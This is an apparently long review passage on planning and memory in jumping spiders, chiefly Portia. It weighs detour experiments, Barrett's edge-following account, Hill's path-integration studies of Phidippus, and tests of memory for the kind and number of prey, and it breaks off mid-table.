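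As in 1997, excluding spiders could not create a preference where there was none, but it does affect the size of the preference. How much it does so depends on the number of spiders the rule excludes.

In the 2019 experiment it removed very few. Cross and Jackson report that fewer than 20% of trials were unsuccessful, and they counted every departure by the exit wall as unsuccessful. There were 120 successful trials with prey, so there must have been fewer than 30 failures, and 21 of those were spiders that took the exit wall. No more than eight can have failed for any other reason. Almost every hungry Portia africana that saw prey therefore spent at least four minutes looking over the scene without any training, which is a notable result in itself. (The 20% figure cannot apply to the leaf trials, in which 30 of the 49 spiders left by the exit wall.)

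For the 2016 experiment, Cross and colleagues report 251 correct and 15 incorrect choices but not the number of discarded trials. The 94% is therefore best read as the accuracy of spiders that inspected the scene and then walked directly to a walkway. It does not measure how often a spider placed on the tower would do both.

### Four routes and two other jumping spiders

All 15 species that succeeded were spider-eaters from one subfamily, so the result may not hold for other jumping spiders. In *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders*, Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson tested two New Zealand species from a different branch of the family. Trite planiceps lives among the rolled-up leaves of flax plants, and Marpissa marina lives on rocky shores.

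Each spider started on a central platform surrounded by four routes. Two were short, with 25 cm of plastic track, and two were long, with 55 cm. One short route and one long route each led to a dead housefly on a wire that a small motor wiggled. The other two each led to a similar wire holding only a cork disc. All four end points were 17 cm from the starting platform and at the same height, so a spider could not judge a route's length by the distance to its end. Once the spider climbed down, it could no longer see what was on the wires.

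| Route | Trite planiceps | Marpissa marina |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with fly | 24 | 15 |
| Short, without fly | 20 | 15 |
| Long, with fly | 7 | 21 |
| Long, without fly | 2 | 12 |

Trite strongly preferred the short routes, but neither species showed a significant preference for the routes with a fly. Among Trite, 58% chose the fly routes, as did 57% of Marpissa, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The samples were too small to reliably detect a real preference of 65%, but large enough to detect one near 94%.

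Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues conclude that spiders can decide on a route before setting out. The preference for short routes is not strong evidence of this. A spider on the ground could not see the flies, but it could probably see much of the track, so it may have chosen a short route only after reaching the ground. A preference for the fly would have been stronger evidence, because spiders could see the flies only from the platform.

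They also looked for three signs of a planned detour in each spider: facing one of the end points just before leaving, taking the route to that end point, and turning back towards the goal along the way. Only 12 of the 53 Trite and 3 of the 63 Marpissa did all three. Every Trite still finished its route, but only 25 Marpissa did. The Marpissa that finished had turned towards the goal more often while still on the platform.

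The tests were too different for a direct comparison, although these results make the spider-eaters look exceptional. Most importantly, the experiment with Trite and Marpissa included no Portia. Its spiders were wild-caught, had to keep track of four routes instead of two, and had no minimum viewing time. The cork discs may also have been better decoys than leaves, because they sat on the same kind of moving wire as the flies.

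Cross and colleagues cite the psychologist Euan Macphail, who warned that one species may do worse than another in such comparisons because of its senses or motivation, even if the two are equally intelligent. The species that ignored Portia's walkways until Cross and Jackson added water are an example. If researchers had run only the dry version, they might have concluded that only Portia could solve the problem.

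In 1994, Trite completed detours of 125 cm, including reversed routes, when it could see a moving lure throughout. Its trouble with the four routes may therefore lie more in remembering which end points had prey than in following an indirect path. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues lean towards this view, and suggest that Trite and Marpissa might manage detours as complex as Portia's if they had some experience first.

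### Risk, shortcuts and habitat

Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks*, gave Portia fimbriata and Trite planiceps the same choice of routes for escaping a stressful situation. The routes differed in length and risk. Portia was more likely to choose the shortest and easiest routes, while Trite decided and escaped more quickly.

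Some spiders ignored the routes the experimenters had provided and found their own shortcuts, and a higher proportion of Portia than of Trite did this. This suggests that Portia was responding to the actual layout, since a spider that could only choose among the provided routes would not have left them. But the spiders were trying to escape and had no hidden prey to remember, so the study compares how the two species judge routes, not how well they remember a target.

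In the doctoral thesis *Spatial abilities in jumping spiders*, Aguilar Argüello combines the two studies to test the clever foraging hypothesis, the idea that animals from more complex habitats are better at finding their way. The ranking fits the hypothesis because Portia fimbriata comes from dense rainforest, Trite from flax and Marpissa from open beaches. Aguilar Argüello calls this support tentative.

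Three species are too few to establish a link with habitat, especially when no single experiment included all three. Portia also differs from the other two in ancestry and in its preference for spiders as prey, and either difference could explain its skill. A better test would compare close relatives from different habitats, or include spartaeines that seldom eat spiders.

The evidence so far points more to a group of skilled species than to a single remarkable genus. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues suggest that Portia's ability to plan ahead without previous experience could be unique among invertebrates, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2016 results, in which spiders from other genera also chose correctly. Portia may seem unusual partly because researchers have studied it so much. Cross complained to Greshko about a similar problem, and Nelson notes that research on jumping spiders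 has long concentrated on a few species with striking colours or unusual behaviour.

### How independent the evidence is

Nearly all of this work is connected to the University of Canterbury. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues list four earlier studies in which jumping spiders chose between one route with prey and one without, and Jackson or his former co-author Michael Tarsitano worked on each of them as an author. Nelson, who worked on the studies of Trite and Marpissa, is also at Canterbury and has published with Jackson.

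Repetition within one group is still some evidence. Between 1997 and 2019 the experiments moved from New Zealand to Kenya, from dry metal rods to walkways over water, and from Portia fimbriata to many other species, so an accidental feature of one apparatus is unlikely to explain the results. Shared habits of method still could, such as how an observer judges where a spider is looking or when to abandon a trial. Cross told Greshko that the experimenters have to hide because the spiders are attracted to blinking, so even the people in the room can affect a trial. If a laboratory with no ties to Canterbury repeated the experiments and scored its videos without knowing which box had held the prey, that would remove much of this doubt.

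Cole Gilbert and Madeleine Perkins of Cornell University gave several species of Phidippus, another genus of jumping spider, a choice between a shorter and a longer path to prey. They described the work in a poster abstract in Cushing (2016), a conference volume. The spiders showed no significant preference when the paths differed by 15%, or 3.4 cm, but they became more likely to take the shorter one as the difference grew towards 75%. When the paths were equally long, most spiders chose the one that ended above the prey, where they could jump down on it.

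This result is independent evidence that jumping spiders compare routes, and it agrees with Trite's preference for short ones. It does not show that Phidippus can work out which path connects to its target, because both paths led to prey. In 2000, Carducci and Jakob found that Phidippus audax failed on reversed routes, the kind that Portia and Trite had both completed. This is some reason to think the differences between species are real.

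The latest independent claim of planning in a jumping spider comes from a 2026 study of nest-building by Zhanqi Chen's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which Mason describes in *Are Jumping Spiders Capable of Innovation?* The team put females of the ant-mimicking species *Toxeus maxillosus* in a dome with no dry corners to nest in. The spiders waited nearly 19 hours on average, about twice as long as spiders in a square box, and then built without stopping. In another test, 16 of 33 spiders used a hanging piece of sponge, and some of them hauled it up with silk to make a sheltered gap.

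Chen's team interprets the long wait as a sign of assessment and planning, but a spider might also delay because the site is poor. The sponge result is more impressive, since the spiders had to change their surroundings before they could use them. Neither test involved choosing a route, so the central result for Portia, that it can pick the one path to prey it can no longer see, still rests mainly on work by Jackson and his collaborators.

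## How the spider looks over a route before leaving

A spider on a lookout can learn where a path leads only by looking along it, so its turns and pauses may show how it chooses a route. Michael Tarsitano and R. Andrew published a study of this behaviour in Portia labiata in 1999, and in 2006 Tarsitano published another on spiders that had to choose while walking. In *Beyond the Brain*, Barrett (2011) brought the findings to a wider audience and used them to argue that Portia does not plan its detours.

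Louise Barrett writes about embodied cognition, the idea that an animal's body and surroundings account for much of the behaviour that people usually credit to its brain. She compares Portia with a robot cricket built by Barbara Webb. The robot steers towards a male cricket's song and approaches the louder of two songs, although it has no separate mechanism for choosing between them. Barrett thinks the spider's detours come from something similarly simple.

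### Complete and broken rampways

Tarsitano and Andrew joined two raised horizontal rampways to a central pole with the prey on it. A support pole held up the outer end of each rampway. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb a support pole, walk inwards along the rampway and climb the central pole. Both rampways were complete in some tests, while in others one had a gap between its support pole and the prey.

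Each spider began on a small raised platform with a view of the whole apparatus. Tarsitano and Andrew recorded where it turned, what it fixated and which route it then took. When both rampways were complete, the spiders looked mostly at the route they would later take, both early and late in the scan. They then headed for the part of that route they had fixated most towards the end of the scan, such as the rampway or its support pole. This fits David Hill's idea of a secondary objective, a visible intermediate place that gives access to the prey.

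When one rampway had a gap, the spiders at first looked mostly at the gap. Later they looked more at the complete rampway. By the end they looked mostly at that rampway and the support pole connected to it, slightly more at the pole than at the rampway. They then took this route.

The shift seems to have come from the way the spiders turned. Spiders looking along the complete rampway tended to keep turning in the same direction, so each fixation fell further from the prey, while those looking along the broken rampway were more likely to reverse and turn back towards the prey.

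Barrett does not give the number of spiders or say how strong these tendencies were. "More likely to reverse" could mean that spiders reversed at the gap nearly every time or only somewhat more often than elsewhere, and a rule based on the reversals would be much less convincing if the difference was small.

It is also somewhat uncertain what the spiders were looking at. Cross and Jackson, using Tarsitano and Andrew's definition, count a fixation whenever the principal eyes face a given part of the apparatus, but the retinas can move inside a spider's head while its body stays still. Jakob, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Lateral eyes direct principal eyes as jumping spiders track objects*, recorded the gaze of the principal eyes directly with an eye tracker built for jumping spiders. Researchers could use such a device to check whether the gaze runs along a rampway and stops at the gap.

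### The edge-following rule

Barrett explains the turns with two rules. The spider keeps turning the same way while a horizontal feature continues, and turns back when the feature ends. It then moves towards whatever it has fixated on most. The table presents this as a procedure and separates researchers' observations from conjecture.

| Step | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start at the prey and look outwards along whatever connects to it | Successive fixations moved away from the prey | The spider is following a horizontal edge |
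| 2. While the edge continues, keep turning the same way | Turns along the complete rampway tended to continue in one direction | Seeing the edge keeps the turn going |
| 3. Where the edge ends, turn back towards the prey | Spiders reversed more often on the broken rampway | The end of the edge triggers the reversal |
| 4. Walk to the part fixated most late in the scan | Spiders headed for that part | The fixations cause the choice |
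| 5. On arrival, face the prey and repeat if necessary | In 1994, Portia fimbriata usually faced the lure from the top of the first pole | The spider picks its next objective in the same way |

Barrett suggests that these rules work through the mechanism that turns a jumping spider towards things it notices. In that mechanism, the place stimulated on a secondary eye's retina determines how many steps the legs take. She does not assume that the spider knows the rules or understands what a gap is. Her suggestion is speculative, because the mechanism responds mainly to movement and a rampway does not move. When Jakob and colleagues masked one pair of secondary eyes, the principal eyes could no longer smoothly track moving disks, but they still scanned stationary objects. Tracing a rampway may therefore depend more on the principal eyes than Barrett's suggestion implies.

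It is also unclear whether, in step 4, a spider goes to a pole because it has looked at that pole a lot, or looks at it a lot because it has already decided to go there. Barrett concedes that "move toward the route fixated most" describes what the spider does without explaining why.

An experimenter could test whether fixations cause the spider's choice by shifting its gaze. Bruce, Daye and colleagues explain in *Attention and distraction in the modular visual system of a jumping spider* that one pair of secondary eyes directs the principal eyes towards new stimuli. A small moving spot beside the wrong pole, late in the scan, should draw extra fixations there. If fixations cause the choice, more spiders should go to that pole. The spot would have to be something Portia does not hunt, or the spider might walk towards it.

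### Running the rule on a broken rampway

Suppose that the prey is straight ahead of the spider, with the broken rampway on the left and the complete one on the right. Each rampway is five fixations long, and the gap comes after the third fixation on the left. (The layout is simplified and the numbers are invented.)

The spider starts by looking at the prey and happens to turn left. It fixates three times along the rampway, reaches the gap, and turns back, fixating twice more on the way to the prey. Because an edge is still in view, it keeps turning right and fixates five times along the complete rampway, then twice on the support pole at the far end. Its first five fixations are therefore on the left side and its last seven on the right. The spider then goes to the correct support pole, on the right.

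This roughly matches the order Tarsitano and Andrew found, in which the spider's attention moves from the gap to the complete route. But the example depends on two things missing from the rules.

The left rampway ends in mid-air and the right one ends at its support pole. A spider that always turned back at the end of a horizontal edge would turn back at the support pole too, and keep sweeping between the pole and the gap. Late in the scan, the real spiders looked at the connected support pole more than anything else, so they evidently treated a junction with a pole differently from a gap. Barrett writes that a spider tracing the rampway will automatically come across the pole, but it also has to respond to the pole as a way down.

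The spider also needs a way to decide when to stop scanning. If it had scanned to the gap and back twice before crossing to the right, it would have made ten fixations on the left and seven on the right. It would then choose the wrong route if it counted every fixation equally, but the correct one if it gave more weight to recent fixations. Researchers can identify the last part of a scan because they know when the spider left. The spider itself needs a cue to leave, and the obvious one would be that its scan has reached a place it can walk to.

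### Running it on a reversed crossover route

On the longest route of the 1997 experiment, the spider had to walk away from the lure and pass the wrong pole. Both rods were unbroken, so a spider that only looked for an unbroken edge would have had no reason to prefer either.

The rule works here because the trace starts at the lure. Working backwards from the dish, the spider's gaze has to follow the rod up for 110 mm, along for 190 mm, down for 160 mm, along for 440 mm and then 350 mm, and down for 150 mm to the board. The spider has to be able to follow any connected edge, because three of these six stretches are vertical and a rule that applied only to horizontal edges would fail at the first one.

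With that change, the reversal causes no difficulty. As the spider traces the rod, it turns further from the lure until its last fixations fall on the foot of the correct pole behind it, and it then walks to that pole. The direction of the lure no longer matters once the trace has begun, so the spider needs no special ability to move away from its prey.

The crossover is harder to explain. The rule can explain how the spider picks the correct pole from the platform, but not how it finds that pole again from the board, where the other pole is nearer. The spider might remember the direction of the correct pole or what stands beside it, or it might keep the pole in view on the way down. It cannot repeat the trace from the board, because the rim of the dish hides the lure.

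Barrett's comparison with the robot cricket is weakest here. The robot can hear the song as it moves and use it to correct its course all the way, but a Portia on the board has no such guide.

### Spiders that could not see the whole route

In the 2006 study, the spider started in a small hole from which it could see only part of the apparatus. One pole led to a complete rampway and another to a dead end. Barrett considers the hole more realistic than a platform because a spider in a forest is unlikely to see all of a long detour at once.

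The spiders now alternated between looking and moving, instead of scanning first and walking afterwards. At first they were as likely to head for the dead-end pole as for the other one. As they went on, they increasingly headed for the complete rampway, and especially for the pole that led up to it. Barrett interprets this to mean that they began with the most conspicuous object in view and later moved towards objects that were connected to each other.

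Barrett concludes that the spiders were not planning, because an animal with a plan would not head for a pole that did not lead to its prey. But the spiders could not yet see which pole was the dead end, so they may have been able to plan and only lacked the information to choose correctly.

The study could be evidence for planning from a platform. If spiders that have seen how the poles connect choose well from the start, and spiders that have not seen this choose no better than chance, then the view from the platform probably makes the difference. This comparison is close to the control missing from the route-choice experiments, which excluded spiders that had not looked long enough, but it is imperfect because the apparatus differed between studies. A single experiment could settle the matter by starting some spiders on a platform and others in a hole, with the same poles in front of them.

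Tarsitano seems not to have shared Barrett's conclusion. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes what appears to be the opening page of his 2006 paper, where Portia "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning". On this view, the spider plans as far as it can see and then looks again. Each stage of a long detour through vegetation could begin with a plan, even if Barrett's "making it up as they go along" is a reasonable description of the whole detour.

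### Searching backwards from the prey

A planning program often represents a problem as a set of places and the connections between them. It can search forwards from the starting place, checking where each move leads. It can also search backwards from the goal, finding the places that lead directly to it, then the places that lead to those, until it finds one it can already reach.

If Pre(X) is the set of places from which one can move directly to a place in X, backward search builds a series of sets:

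B₀ = {goal}, B₁ = Pre(B₀), B₂ = Pre(B₁), and so on.

On the apparatus with a gap, B₀ is the prey and B₁ is the central pole. B₂ contains the complete rampway and the inner piece of the broken one. Only the support pole of the complete rampway leads to anything in B₂, so it is the only new place in B₃. The search ends there because the spider can walk to that pole.

The spider's scan resembles depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last junction and tries another. Turning back at the gap corresponds to that return. The spider would not have to store the whole route, because the last place it finds is also the first place to go. Cross and colleagues similarly say that the spider mainly has to decide how to reach the start of the correct path, and that it need not plan every turn after that.

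Tracing a route back from the prey may work especially well in plants. If a shrub's main stem divides into three branches, and each branch divides into three again until there have been four divisions, the shrub has 81 twigs. A spider searching upwards from the base might have to check all of them to find the prey, while one tracing back from the prey passes only four forks, each with just one branch leading down. Vines and touching leaves add other connections in a real thicket, but working backwards should still save a good deal of looking.

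If a spider traces the rampways back from its prey, rejects the one with the gap and then walks to the other because of that scan, it is planning, since it has used information about where the routes lead before setting off. This is true even if each step of the scan is a simple response to an edge, just as a computer's search is made of simple steps. The rule for responding to edges therefore describes how the spider plans and is not an alternative to planning.

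Barrett has a more demanding idea of planning, which she associates with sudden insight and with keeping an internal representation of the goal while it is out of sight. She accepts calling the scanning "planning" as long as we remember how different the mechanism is from what people usually mean by the word, so much of the disagreement is about terminology. Her evidence counts against the idea that the spider solves the problem through sudden insight, but Cross and colleagues reject that idea too. They saw the spider assess the scene and then act, with no "eureka moment".

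### How simple the rule is

A rule about edges is harder to apply than it sounds. People see edges without effort, but getting a computer to find edges and lines in an image turned out to be very hard. Textured surfaces produce many false edges, and a real edge often fades out and reappears further along. Lewicki and colleagues quote the vision scientist David Marr, who recalled that hardly anyone in the 1960s expected this difficulty.

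In a forest, a vine that passes behind a leaf seems to have a gap in it, and two stems that cross in the spider's view can seem joined. Bare poles and rampways in a laboratory avoid most of these problems. A spider that turned back at every apparent gap in a forest would reject many good routes. To trace a route reliably, it would need some way to judge which gaps are real, perhaps by using distance or looking again from another place. Lewicki and colleagues argue that the spider has to identify the ground and the objects it can walk along, as well as the prey.

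Barrett suggests that the eyes do much of this work. As the retinas sweep across the image in particular patterns, they may pick out some features and filter out the rest. This would leave less for the brain to process, which might make the task easier for a small animal. This filtering would not tell the spider which features connect to the prey, and the spider would still have to combine narrow views taken at different times.

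### The reply from Cross and Jackson

Cross and Jackson wrote in 2019 that the combined evidence of planning in Portia is "out of step" with Barrett's claim that the spider makes up for its small brain with simple rules. They called Portia a Popperian creature, Daniel Dennett's name for an animal that selects among possible actions internally before trying any. They also cited the computer scientist Hector Geffner, who described planning as "thinking before acting" and distinguished it from hard-wired responses and learning by trial and error.

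An inherited edge-following procedure would be hard-wired, but the route it produced would depend on the scene, so the procedure does not fit neatly into any one of Geffner's categories. Cross and colleagues accept that Portia's skill can be both inborn and flexible. By their reasoning, then, evidence that Portia plans does not rule out that it does so using simple rules.

The edge-following rule would predict some of Cross and Jackson's results. In the 2019 study, no spider that had seen leaves took the walkway, which makes sense if the trace has to start from prey. In the 2016 study, both walkways were complete, and spiders that traced back from the lures would have reached the correct one. Under this rule, the lures do not have to stay in place once the spider has finished looking.

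The causeway results are harder to explain with Barrett's rules. When the causeway was there, two unbroken paths joined the prey display to the platform, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. The walkway was much longer than the causeway, so it offered more places to fixate, yet most of the spiders went to the front edge. Gilbert and Perkins, in *Spatial cognition in jumping spiders*, likewise found that Phidippus tends to take the shorter of two paths when the difference is large enough. Comparing path lengths requires more than checking for gaps.

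Water is another problem for a rule based only on edges. In the 2019 apparatus the water was almost level with the platform and the walkway, so the direct route was not a gap like those Tarsitano and Andrew used. To reject that route, the spider had to recognise the water as a surface it would not walk on. One could add this to the rule, along with a preference for short routes, a response to support poles and a way to stop. Each addition is reasonable, but together they make the procedure look less like a reflex and more like an assessment of routes.

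Cross and Jackson could have tested the rule more directly. They timed how long each spider looked at the important parts of the scene, but they did not report how it divided that time among them. If spiders that took the walkway had looked mostly at the walkway before leaving, and spiders that went to the front edge had looked mostly there, that would support Barrett's link between fixation and choice. Finding that both groups had looked at the same things would count against it.

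Cross's later reply, in *Comparative Cognition*, relies less on detours. She points out that Portia can learn to search for a particular kind of hidden spider, and that it behaves differently when the type or number of prey changes out of its view. These results are good evidence that Portia remembers its prey, but they don't show how it chooses a route, because a spider could find its path by following edges and also remember the prey at the end of it.

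The edge-following rule is much less useful for explaining why spiders on the wrong route in 1997 so often turned back at the top of the first pole. They could not see the lure from there, so they would have had to start a new trace from a remembered position.

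## What jumping spiders remember about prey they cannot see

The spiders that turned back early on the wrong route in 1997 may have remembered where the lure was. A spider could remember the location of prey without remembering what kind it was or how many there were. The prey's position is useful while the spider is walking, but kind and number matter mostly when the prey comes back into view and the spider has to decide whether to attack.

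Researchers have separately tested jumping spiders' memory for the position, kind and number of prey they can no longer see. The best measurements for position come from Phidippus, while the tests for kind and number used Portia africana.

### Phidippus and the missing fly

Phidippus spiders often wait near the top of a plant in an open field. From there they can see prey they can reach only by climbing down and back up. Hill (1979), in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, imitated these plants with wooden dowels and paper leaves, and used a dead fly on a long hair as the lure. In most of the experiments he hid the fly as soon as the spider had turned to face it. The spider would set off anyway, stop partway, and turn to face where the fly had been.

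Hill first checked whether the spiders look at a route before they take it. He joined four upright dowels with strips of green paper so that the only path to the fly led off to one side. He alternated between two mirror-image versions, so always turning left or always turning right would not have worked.

| Spider | Trials | Faced the path before moving | Ran towards the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female Phidippus pulcherrimus | 41 | 41 | 41 |
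| Female Phidippus pulcherrimus | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Female Phidippus regius | 38 | 30 | 34 |
| Male Phidippus regius | 40 | 34 | 35 |

The spiders ran towards the path in 150 of 159 trials, usually after turning to face it. Hill had picked individuals that would chase a lure repeatedly, and he tested each of them about 40 times. The table therefore covers four keen, practised spiders, although all four behaved similarly. In similar set-ups with no visible path, the spiders generally made a long series of turns, and Hill presumed that they were looking for a path.

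The path was a secondary objective, like the support poles that Portia labiata headed for in Tarsitano and Andrew's experiments. A spider that walks towards a secondary objective must keep some record of the prey's position to find the prey again. Hill measured how accurate that record was.

### How far the spider should turn

Suppose that a spider on a straight horizontal bar sees a fly at distance D, at an angle A from the direction of the bar. The fly is D sin A to the side of the bar and D cos A further along it. If the spider walks a distance S along the bar, the sideways distance stays the same and the forward distance shrinks by S. To face the fly, the spider must now turn through a larger angle B, where

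tan B = D sin A / (D cos A − S).

For example, a fly might be 25 cm away at 45 degrees, which puts it 17.7 cm to the side and 17.7 cm ahead. After the spider walks 10 cm straight ahead, the fly is still 17.7 cm to the side but only 7.7 cm ahead. The spider should therefore turn about 66 degrees. If it turned 45 degrees, as though it had not moved, it would look about 7 cm to one side of the fly.

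Hill tested one female in the dark. He switched off the overhead light as soon as she turned to run along the bar, and counted only the trials in which she finished her next turn before it came back on several seconds later. In all 120 such trials, she turned to the correct side of the bar. The fly had been about 25 cm away, and she walked 6.8 cm on average. At those distances, if she first saw the fly 30 to 60 degrees from the bar, her second turn would have to be 10 to 15 degrees larger than her first to face its position. Her second turns were larger by 12.6 degrees on average.

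That is close to the right answer, but a spider could produce about the same average by always adding 13 degrees to its first turn, without keeping track of how far it had walked. Hill tested this possibility by always showing the fly at 35 degrees and using the natural variation in how far the spider ran. The table gives the turns predicted by the formula for two of the distances he used.

| Distance walked | Turn needed if the fly was 13.6 cm away | Turn needed if the fly was 19.4 cm away |
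|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 35° | 35° |
| 5 cm | 52° | 46° |
| 10 cm | 82° | 62° |

The female that Hill tested turned further when she had walked further, with a correlation of 0.91 for the nearer fly and 0.85 for the more distant one. A spider that added a fixed amount would make the same turn in every row, so this female must have had some measure of how far she had gone.

She also took account of how far away the fly had been. Hill calculated the fly distance for which each turn would have been exactly right. When the fly had been 13.6 cm away, the calculated distance averaged 12.8 cm. The spiders were accurate only up to a limit, which ranged from 10 to 20 cm in different spiders. Beyond that limit, the error in the turn can still be small. In the worked example above, a spider that treated the fly as 20 cm away instead of 25 cm would turn 74 degrees instead of 66.

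Path integration means keeping track of a place by combining the distances and directions one has moved. Animals are best known for using it to return to a nest, but Phidippus used the same calculation to keep track of a place where it had never been.

It is unclear how the spider measures its own walking. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a review of research methods, describes two possibilities from other animals. Desert ants walked too far when experimenters lengthened their legs and not far enough when experimenters shortened them, which suggests that the ants keep a tally of their steps. The wolf spider Lycosa tarantula judges distance partly by how the scene moves past its eyes. Phidippus could not have done that in the dark, so it probably relied on its own movements.

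### What the spider measures direction against

To remember the direction of its prey, a spider needs something to measure it against. In the bar experiments the spider could use the bar, but real plants are seldom straight and often move.

Jumping spiders may also use gravity to remember the direction of prey. Hill let 13 spiders leap from a platform at a fly lure and pulled the lure away before they landed. Each spider swung on its silk line, climbed back up, and turned to roughly the slope at which it had first seen the lure. In another experiment, he rotated a bar by 90 degrees in a vertical plane while the spider was running along it. The spider then followed the lure's original direction relative to gravity rather than its direction relative to the bar.

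A spider on a vertical stem cannot use gravity to tell north from south. Hill built a plant with identical branches pointing in four directions and showed the spider a fly near one of them. While the spider wound its way up the stem, he removed the fly and turned the plant 90 degrees. The spider could then face either the original direction of the fly or the branch where the fly had been.

| Surroundings | Trials | Faced the original direction | Faced the branch | Faced elsewhere |
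|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white cylinder | 210 | 10 | 177 | 23 |
| Open room | 202 | 87 | 110 | 5 |
| Outdoors in sunlight | 112 | 88 | 22 | 2 |

Inside the plain cylinder, the spiders nearly always faced the branch. They could have recognised its place on the plant or kept track of their own turns around the stem, since rotating the plant would not have disrupted either method. When the spiders could see a room or a landscape, many used those surroundings instead. In sunlight, shadows on the plant may have helped too.

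These results make it hard to explain the turns as a reversal of an earlier movement. Many arthropods that have to turn one way will turn back the other way when they can, and Hill considered whether Phidippus remembers the direction of its prey in a related way. But undoing the first turn would not correct for the distance walked or explain why the view of the room affected where the spiders looked.

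Hill's last test combined horizontal and vertical movement. Eight spiders climbed to a position above and to one side of where the fly had been, so they had to turn both down and across to face that spot. They clearly corrected for both movements in 158 of 198 trials and for neither in only two.

### From Phidippus to Portia

Hill's spiders belonged to a different genus, and their runs in his bar experiments averaged only between about 4 and 13 cm and took seconds. Portia can be out of sight of its prey for much longer, on a route of more than a metre. Path integration gets less accurate with distance because each error carries over into the rest of the journey. A spider that misjudged a single turn by 5 degrees and then walked a metre would be almost 9 cm off course. The longest route in the 1997 study had 1.4 m of rod with five bends.

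The Portia that turned towards the lure from the top of the first pole in 1994 behaved much like Hill's spiders, but they could see the lure from there, so they did not need to remember it. Hill's method would work well on Portia. An experimenter could let the spider see the lure from the platform, remove the lure, and measure the direction the spider faces at each bend. Turns that became less accurate along the route would suggest path integration, while turns that stayed accurate would mean the spider was probably using landmarks.

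Remembering the prey's position would not be enough to choose a route. The spider would also need to know which pole connected to that position, as the spiders apparently did when Cross and Jackson removed the prey in 2016.

*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* treats path integration as a good sign of working memory, and also attributes working memory to any animal that returns to a home it cannot sense directly. The second claim seems too broad, since a spider can get home by following its own silk. Hill's experiments avoid this problem because no silk led to the fly.

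### A different spider behind the shutter

A spider that remembers only the position of hidden prey should not react differently if different prey appears there. Cross and Jackson (2013), in *Specialised use of working memory by Portia africana, a spider-eating salticid* (salticids are jumping spiders), tested whether Portia notices such a substitution. They used a method that psychologists developed for babies and other subjects that cannot describe what they remember. The subject sees a scene, loses sight of it, and then sees either the same scene or a changed one. If it behaves differently when the scene has changed, researchers call this expectancy violation. Studies of babies usually measure how long they look, but Cross and Jackson recorded whether the spider attacked.

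The test spiders were adult females, 9 mm long, that had grown up in the laboratory and had not eaten for a week. None had encountered the kinds of prey used in the experiment. Each spider walked up a sloping metal ramp to within 50 mm of a lure in a small window, close enough to leap at it. Once the spider had faced the lure for 30 seconds, an opaque shutter came down for 90 seconds. Behind it, the experimenter either put the same lure back or replaced it with another. The shutter then rose, and the spider had five minutes to leap.

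Experimenters abandoned no more than 10% of the trials in any group, so nearly all the spiders stayed on the ramp while the shutter was down. They may have been waiting for the prey to return, or Portia may just behave this way. It is unclear which, because the experiment had no group that faced a shutter without having seen any prey.

In some trials the kind of prey changed but its orientation stayed the same. Cross and Jackson used three pairs, and tested each pair in both orders, with 35 or 50 spiders in each group:

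- two species of Argyrodes, small spiders that steal food from other spiders' webs
- Pycnacantha and the brown form of Arachnura, both orb-weavers
- the brown and yellow forms of Arachnura

Significantly fewer spiders leapt in all six comparisons than in the matching trials where the same lure returned. The size of the effect varied a good deal. If about half of all the spiders leapt, the test results imply a drop of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points when a brown Arachnura replaced a yellow one. The drop would be around 60 points when a Pycnacantha replaced a brown Arachnura. (These are estimates from the chi-square values and the sizes of the groups.)

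In the other trials, the kind of prey stayed the same but the lure had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. None of these eight comparisons showed a significant effect once Cross and Jackson had corrected for repeated testing. One came fairly close, with a p-value of 0.04, but if orientation had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one value that low more than a quarter of the time. The trials could have missed a small effect of orientation, because groups of 35 are only large enough to reliably detect a drop of about 35 points or more.

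Cross and Jackson had predicted this difference, because living prey often turns round while it is out of sight. They think Portia is more likely to store the kind of prey separately from its orientation than to rotate a remembered image until it fits, as people seem to do in some tasks. Rotating an image would presumably take time, but the spiders that leapt at turned prey were no slower than the rest. Cross and Jackson also argue that the spider does not compare the new view with a fixed image of the old one, since that image would no longer match after the prey had turned.

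Changing the lure affected whether the spiders attacked, but those that did attack were no slower to leap. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* says the spiders looked longer at the changed prey before approaching it, but the experiment did not find this. Cross and Jackson suspect the spiders did not hesitate because the ramp left them exposed, so a spider that saw something unexpected may have preferred to leave rather than stay to inspect it. They planned to repeat the experiment with some cover on the ramp, and predicted that the spiders would then hesitate.

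### What "kind" might mean to the spider

The experiment does not show which features the spiders compared. Cross and Jackson paired an 8 mm Arachnura with a 5 mm Pycnacantha, so size alone might explain the largest effect. The two Argyrodes species were the same length but differed in outline and leg posture. The two forms of Arachnura were the best match, and the spiders probably responded to their colour, although one form may also have looked brighter.

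It is also unclear where the memory came from. The spider might have learned what the first lure looked like during the half-minute it spent facing it and the few minutes at most it took to walk up the ramp. Cross and Jackson think it more realistic that Portia africana is born with some form of template for each common kind of prey, and that a brief look is enough to bring the right one into working memory. They cite other work in which the smell of a particular prey made jumping spiders more attentive to its appearance, even though the spiders had never seen it.

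All the prey in the shutter experiment live in the same habitat as Portia africana, so either explanation could be right. Testing spiders with prey from another continent, or with artificial prey of an invented shape, would help to show which one is. Spiders that relied on inborn templates should have trouble noticing when one unfamiliar shape replaced another, while spiders that had learned what the lure looked like should notice the change as easily as before.

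### One, two and many

Portia africana often meets several prey spiders at once, any of which might be dangerous. In *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator*, Cross and Jackson (2017) tested whether Portia remembers how many there were. The test spiders were juveniles, 5 mm long. From the top of a tower, each spider could see a group of one to six lures. To reach them, it had to climb down, walk away from the lures, follow a walkway over water and climb a second tower with opaque walls. A short ramp led from the top of the second tower to the lures.

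When the spider reached the bottom of the second tower, the experimenter removed the lures and then set up either the same scene or a different one. The spider saw this scene only when it reached the top. It could then cross the ramp to the prey or leave by another path.

The table shows which changes made significantly fewer spiders cross. The middle column gives the larger number divided by the smaller.

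| Numbers of prey | Ratio | Fewer spiders crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | Yes |
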